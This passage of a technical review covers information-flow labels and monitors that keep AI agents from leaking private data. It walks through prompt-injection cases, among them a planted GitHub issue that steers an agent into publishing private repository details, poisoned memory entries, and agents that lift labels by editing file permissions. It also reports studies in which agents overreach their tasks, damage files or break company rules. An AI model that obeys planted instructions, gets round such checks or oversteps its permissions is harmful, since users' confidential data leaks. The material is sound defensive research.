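A judge should try to work out the secret as Eve would. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained a small model to keep exploitable information from the other party in a conversation. In the main version, the judge used in training had an opponent model try to infer the secrets from each reply. Replacing this with a check against a fixed list of protected items raised leakage from 19.0% to 41.6%, because the trained model had learned to avoid only the obvious disclosures. A judge's failure to infer the secret doesn't prove that Eve can't, because she may know more. In Li and colleagues' tests of masked interviews, one attacker identified 26 speakers and another identified 40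 from the same texts.

### Approval by a person

The remaining option is to ask Ana. A prompt that shows only the tool and its arguments would have her confirm that she wants to email Eve, which she already requested. With a lineage record, the monitor can display a more useful prompt: "This email draws on the Leeds staff note, which only you and Ben may read. Eve is not on the list. The sentence concerned is 'Its team will be one smaller from the spring.' Send it?"

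The source and the recipient come from the labels. Microsoft suggests showing where untrusted data came from, what the agent would share more widely and with whom. Identifying the sentence that drew on the note is harder, because a conservative label covers the whole email. The monitor has to estimate which sentence it was, and a wrong estimate could direct Ana's attention to a harmless sentence.

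Ordinary code should also write the question, because an agent that has read a planted instruction could word it misleadingly. Under Microsoft's sample rule, an attacker's text can cause the question to appear, and in that case the release is robust only if Ana notices.

The evidence suggests that people often don't read permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test described on the blog Hyrax, in which testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used its results to justify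 making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but participants who had to approve each step still accepted 96 of 238 actions that went beyond their task (40%). Another group wrote their own rules about when the agent should ask, and accepted 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that reached them (67%). Their rules had already filtered those actions, so the higher rate doesn't show that writing rules made people careless. But in the initial sample, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than asking every time.

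Badly designed prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, it showed a command to run a script but not what the script would do. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

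Asking fewer questions would probably help. Kolluri and colleagues' approval counts showed that label checks reduce the number of questions, and remembering earlier answers reduces it further. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. In GAAP, one careless "yes" about the staff note could permit every later disclosure of it to Eve.

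### Fixed rules or a judgement of context

Researchers disagree about whether a model's judgement should ever be enough to lift a label. *Agent libOS* takes the strict position that a classifier may block a release or refer it to someone, but may never permit one. Each release works only once and applies only to an exact text, recipient, agent and version of the sources. If Ana approves the email to Eve and the agent then changes a word, the approval no longer applies.

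An attacker who fools the classifier therefore still can't do anything the rules would have refused. The drawback is more refusals and more questions. In FlowSeal's tests, no harmless task was completed when automatic refusal replaced the model's verdict, which shows how serious this drawback can be when nobody answers the questions. Strict systems also depend on people to decide difficult cases, and a tired person may approve an email that the label correctly stopped.

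The other position draws on contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. As Huang and colleagues summarise it, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its social context. A list of readers can't fully express such norms. Dan isn't on the staff note's list, so a tracker would stop Ana's agent from emailing him about when his own job ends. Ben is on the list, so the tracker would let the agent mention Dan's departure in a birthday invitation to Ben. A model that understands the situation could get both cases right.

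Systems of this kind ask a model whether a flow of information is appropriate, and the answer can depend on what the recipient already has. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) therefore counts everything the system has authorised for a recipient, including items still on their way. It assumes that a message acceptable for someone who knows a lot is also acceptable for someone who knows less. That is reasonable when the danger comes from combining facts. It fails if the model approves a message about Dan's departure because the recipient is counted as already knowing about it when she doesn't.

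With a model as the judge, harmless work can continue without a question each time, and the classifier's 89% against the testers' 13.6% suggests that a model may review some actions better than people do. But that test concerned dangerous commands, and the *InferPriv* results show how easily models leave private clues in ordinary messages. A model's mistakes are also repeatable, so someone who finds a wording that the judge accepts can use it again, while an honest user like Ana runs into the same mistake only by chance.

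Letting a model lift labels is therefore easier to justify for honest requests over trusted documents than for text that strangers can influence. Letting it only block is safer in both settings and would sometimes be enough. For example, such a model might block the summary of the staff note that Microsoft's sample rule lets through. But it couldn't release "Improved login security", which stays restricted until a fixed rule or a person releases it.

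## Keeping labels across memory, tools and other agents

A restriction can disappear without anyone lifting it when a program stores a text without its label. Suppose the monitor refuses to email Eve the merged summary about Leeds, and Ana's agent saves the summary for later. The summary then leaves the session in which the loop computed its label, (untrusted, {Ana, Ben}), and enters programs that may have no place to store that label.

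### Four places to lose a label

Ana's agent writes the summary to its memory, a store of notes that later sessions can search. A week later, a new session retrieves the summary and passes it to a second agent, which saves it to a file.

| Step | What the system must store | Who must pass it on | Effect of losing the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving to memory | The label, and which versions of the note and web page the agent used | The application, when it writes the entry | The summary looks like any other note the agent made |
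| Retrieving it later | The same record, under the entry's identifier | The memory tool, along with the text | The new session's context stays (trusted, everyone) |
| Sending it to a second agent | A copy of the record, attached to the message | The program that carries messages between agents | The second agent treats the summary as unrestricted |
| Saving it to a file | The label, under the file's path | A gateway in front of the file tool | Anyone who may open the folder may read the summary |

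In the new session, Ana might ask for a few lines about Leeds for Eve. If the memory tool returns only text, the reader policy and the action policy both allow an email they would have refused a week earlier. (The baseline in NeuroTaint's tests missed most flows between sessions or agents.)

Losing the untrusted mark can do more damage, because an attacker's instruction in memory would reach every later session as trusted text. SC Media, a security trade publication, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor and advises companies to log every write to memory. A log helps investigators afterwards, but the monitor needs the label to refuse a tool call.

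Updating an old note can also remove a restriction. If the agent merges the Leeds summary with this week's public news, the new entry needs the join of both labels. If the application labels the entry using only the news, it accidentally declassifies the summary.

The record has to identify the version of each source that the agent read. A system could instead store only pointers to the sources and look up their permissions each time. If Ana then removed Ben from the note's readers, he would lose access to the summary too. But if Ana deleted the sentence about Dan from the note and shared the rest with Eve, the lookup would let Eve read the old summary, which still contains the deleted fact.

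Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit defines a record that holds a hash of the data (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes), the source, a sensitivity level, the type of transformation and an expiry date. In the documentation's example, one agent summarises a customer record for another, and the summary stays "confidential". Like the toolkit's session mark, the record has no list of readers. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list the lineage of memory as an open problem, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued covers a complete chain of provenance.

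The monitor can treat saving the file as a release to everyone who may open the folder, and refuse if Eve is one of them. This is simpler than storing a label. The folder's permissions then protect the text even if another program renames the file, which would break a gateway's list of labelled paths. The untrusted mark would still need separate storage.

Some tools keep data between calls without saving an ordinary file. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is part of the official specification of MCP, the common interface between agents and tools. It advises a server that keeps data such as a shopping basket to return an identifier, which the model includes in later calls. Suppose Ana's agent adds the summary to draft_17, and a later call publishes draft_17. That call's only argument is a harmless identifier, so the gateway has to look up the label of the draft it identifies.

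### When a summary replaces the conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Before a long conversation reaches that limit, an application may have the model summarise the older messages and continue from the summary. The model reads all of those messages to write it, so if their labels are ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the summary needs the label

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ.

Suppose a summary of 30 messages, including the staff note, reads "Ana is preparing a briefing on Leeds. Eve hasn't confirmed her parking space." The summary doesn't mention a departure, but only Ana and Ben may read it.

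The basic loop handles this correctly without any change because its context label never falls. Designs that label each message separately can fail. If the application deletes the 30 messages and adds the summary without a label, the join of the remaining labels may be (trusted, everyone). An event graph can fail in a similar way unless the monitor adds an edge to the summary from every event the summary replaced, and keeps those events after their text has left the conversation.

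Even with the right label, a merged summary makes the agent less useful, because a screener such as RTBAS's has to mask all of it or none of it. Before the messages were summarised, the screener could have masked the staff note and left the messages about parking. An application could avoid this by having the model write two summaries, one from the messages anyone may read and one from everything. The planner would keep the public summary and access the other through a variable.

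The user's own messages should stay outside the summary. FORGE's policy, for instance, accepts some destinations only if they appear in the user's request. A summary that reads "Ana wants the briefing sent to this address" might reflect what Ana wrote or a web page that misled the model. The monitor can check which only if the application has kept Ana's messages word for word.

### Where the first label comes from

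File permissions are the easiest source for a label's readers, and for the staff note they list Ana and Ben. For email, Microsoft uses the sender and recipients. In its example about sales figures, the agent's reply could go only to Alex. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have answered him without asking.

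GitHub's tool server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. According to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, the function that labels a list of issues takes only one input, whether the repository is private. Untrusted text can therefore be labelled as trusted, for example when a support worker pastes a customer's email into a private issue.

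A tool's own description can supply a default. MCP has four hints that indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client, the part of an agent application that calls the tools, should assume the worst about a tool without hints. Many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

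Microsoft suggests deriving labels from this information. Its rules label results from a tool that reaches the outside world as untrusted and results from a tool that requires a login as private, and they assume that every argument may flow into the result. These rules would cover Ana's file and web tools without tool-specific code. But "private" doesn't specify who may read the note, so a cautious monitor would block an email to Ben as well as one to Eve.

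Labels from any of these sources can be wrong. If an administrator accidentally moves the staff note to a folder that contractors can open, its label becomes (trusted, everyone). The memory entry, the second agent's copy and the file all inherit this wrong label, and the reader policy lets the email go to Eve.

A label that is too loose is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because only the strict one blocks work and draws complaints. Once someone notices the mistake, the company can use stored lineage to find and relabel everything the agent made from the mislabelled note, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

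### Protecting labels from the agent

A label written into the text is unreliable. The staff note could begin with "Readers: Ana and Ben", but a summary might leave that line out, and an attacker could write "Readers: everyone" on a web page. Labels have to be stored where ordinary code controls them.

Microsoft puts labels in an MCP field called _meta, which holds extra information about a call or its result. The agent's application fills in the field, so the model never writes its own label. One label can cover the whole call while another covers a single argument. In Microsoft's example, a call to post a Teams message is labelled untrusted overall, but the message text is labelled trusted and has two permitted readers.

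An agent can also change a label indirectly. If it has a tool for sharing files, it could add Eve to the staff note's readers and reread the note, which would now have the label (trusted, {Ana, Ben, Eve}). A monitor therefore has to treat permission changes as declassification.

The server is another weak point, because it supplies the hints and sometimes the labels. The MCP specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol project points out that a server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. In practice, most clients trust a server simply because someone installed it.

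Stored records also need protection from tampering. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they reviewed have a reported way to detect it.

### SAMOS and labels on tools

Labelling every piece of data takes work, so *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, labels the tools instead. Its system, SAMOS, is a gateway between an agent and its MCP servers. A developer or administrator gives each tool one confidentiality level, high or low, for what it reads and another for what it writes. They can also list the network addresses, folders and programs the tool may use, and the company can use these lists to restrict the environment in which the tool runs.

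The gateway also keeps a level for each session. Ntousakis illustrates this with an attack on GitHub's MCP server:

1. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository. The session starts at low.
2. The agent lists the issues. One contains a planted instruction to read all the author's repositories and publish personal details in the public one.
3. The agent tries to open a private repository, which has a high level.
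4. The gateway refuses, because the session has already read public content.

SAMOS thus stops the attack before the agent reads anything private. Microsoft's policy for the same attack lets the agent read private data and blocks only the later public post. An honest user could therefore still combine a public bug report with private code and save the result privately, which SAMOS would refuse at step 4.

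A label on the tool also works poorly when the tool's arguments determine who receives the data. The tool that reads GitHub files can open both public and private repositories. Ntousakis proposes either having the tool report each file's level or splitting the tool in two. Ana's email tool has the same problem because it can send to both Ben and Eve. SAMOS would let the staff note go to Eve if the tool's write level were high, and would block it from going to Ben if the level were low.

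Ntousakis tests SAMOS only against this attack and reports no benchmark scores, timings or false-refusal rates, so no measurements support the claim that SAMOS preserves the server's normal functions. The design also assumes that the tools behave correctly, and Ntousakis names manual labelling and the two-level scale as its main limitations.

SAMOS opens a new session whenever a client connects, but the July revision of MCP has since removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A gateway now needs its own way to recognise which calls belong to the same run. If it mistook the second half of Ana's run for a new one, the level would fall back to low.

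### Whether MCP itself carries labels

MCP had not adopted labels for sensitivity or trust by early October 2026. The specification of 28 July lets a server attach an audience, a priority and a modification time to content. In the specification's examples, the audience values are "user" and "assistant", so the field can't be used to name Ana and Ben.

SEP-1913 is a proposal by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity annotations in the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April, lists it as a draft and leaves open whether tool responses should carry annotations at all. The project's index of accepted and final proposals runs to 5 October and doesn't include it.

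Until then, developers can use _meta, as Microsoft does. This works when the same company runs the client and the server. An off-the-shelf client ignores a _meta entry it doesn't recognise, so the label has no effect.

Standard labels would still need to be enforced. The project's March post distinguishes hints, which are useful even when some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which must be true to be useful. It recommends putting contracts in the authorisation system or the program that runs the agent. A list of permitted readers is a contract by this definition.

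### Agents that each know part of the rules

Suppose Ana's company has one agent for staff matters and another for contractors. The staff agent sends the merged summary to the contractor agent, which prepares to email it to Eve. Only the staff department knows that the information is restricted. The contractor agent could have received the same two sentences from a public announcement, so a check that uses only that agent's knowledge cannot determine whether they are restricted.

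*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, in which Wu and Gong described the Titan case, proposes a system called Distributed Sentinel. A small program called a sidecar runs beside each agent and intercepts its messages and tool calls. For Ana's company, it would work like this:

1. The staff agent's sidecar attaches a signed token to the message. The token identifies the source and carries its restrictions.
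2. The contractor agent writes the email.
3. Its sidecar asks the staff department's sidecar whether data from that source may go to an outsider.
4. The answer is false, and the sidecar blocks the email.

The answer reveals one bit but not the reason for the restriction. Wu and Gong acknowledge that someone could learn more by asking many questions.

The procedure for these queries loops over the tokens received and allows the action if none produces a refusal. If the token is lost, no query is made and only the contractor department's own rules apply. The token format also has no hash of the message, so the signature can't be used to check whether a token belongs to the text it accompanies. Wu and Gong assume that no agent is under an attacker's control and leave prompt injection out of scope.

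Wu and Gong's benchmark has 160 workflows that break a company rule and 40 that don't, with 17 agents in seven departments. Each agent's instructions contain only the rules its own department would know. They first counted how many of the 160 violations each model carried out, then applied Sentinel to the same decisions.

| Model | Violations without Sentinel | Violations with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
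| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.6% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 97.5% | 5.0% |

Wu and Gong conclude that Sentinel complements a model's own caution. I am less sure, given the counts behind the percentages. Sentinel missed eight of the 156 violations that GPT-5.4-mini carried out, but nine of the 22 that Opus carried out. At the GPT-5.4-mini rate, it would have missed about one of Opus's violations.

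Wu and Gong attribute the misses to the small language model that reads a message and decides which company records it concerns. Its mistakes can give a message the wrong token. Their theorem that rewording can't remove a restriction assumes that the tokens already record the right sources, which in their system depends partly on the model recognising what a text is about.

In a separate comparison of detectors, Sentinel caught 154 of the 160 violations (96%). A GPT-5.4 judge that looked at one action at a time caught 74%, and keyword rules caught 48%. The largest difference was in side-channel cases, where an agent infers a secret from harmless-looking data. Sentinel caught 19 of these 20 cases, and the other two methods caught none. But the evaluation code in the appendix includes a special rule for side-channel attacks and a limit on cumulative risk, so these results don't measure the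 effect of the tokens alone.

Removing the tokens lowered the F1 score from 0.95 to 0.53, and removing the queries between departments lowered it to 0.62. Because four fifths of the cases are violations, a system that blocked everything would score 0.89, which is higher than the GPT-5.4 judge's 0.85.

Sentinel's precision and accuracy imply that it also blocked about 11 of the 40 harmless workflows, more than a quarter, while the other two methods blocked none. The 24 security staff, developers and compliance officers in Wu and Gong's user study expected it to block less than 2% of legitimate operations. In an office where most messages are harmless, these refusals would probably cause more complaints than the delay of 106 milliseconds per action, including 90 milliseconds to read the text and identify the records.

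### What developers had released by October 2026

Microsoft's public documentation goes furthest. The context label in GitHub Copilot CLI is experimental, and users have to turn it on with the FIDES_IFC setting. It enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server, which can also return labels if the user requests them in its configuration.

Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway for servers that don't provide labels. Each tool on an added server needs a description of its output format, a function that passes labels from its arguments to its result, and a policy. Tool hints can replace the function and the policy, with the loss of precision described above.

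The Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, comes closest to the research designs. Its Python core package includes a security module that works much like FIDES, storing untrusted results in variables and using an isolated model to read them. If a tool call breaks the policy, the module blocks it or asks a person to approve it, depending on the configuration.

GitHub takes a different approach in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents on repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes labels made of tags. An agent may read a resource only if the agent has all of the resource's secrecy tags, and may write only to places that have all of the agent's secrecy tags. If the staff note were tagged "Leeds staff", an agent without that tag couldn't open it, and an agent with the tag couldn't post in a public channel.

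GitHub bases an item's integrity level on who wrote it, how that person is connected to the repository, and whether the project has merged the content into its main branch. A gateway removes anything below the chosen level before the model receives it, and logs the removal. This blocks strangers' useful bug reports along with their planted instructions. An isolated model could still have extracted the bug from such a report.

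In August 2026, SC Media claimed that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs an agent's loop) had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Copilot CLI's documented features are consistent with this, because a context label doesn't separate the planner from what it reads. SC Media's reporting is the only evidence given here for the other developers' products.

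The claim is too broad if it covers frameworks for building agents, because Microsoft's security module supports the dual LLM pattern. But a developer has to configure that module, and unlike CaMeL, it doesn't make the planner write a complete program in advance. Neither Microsoft nor GitHub describes a product that works that way.
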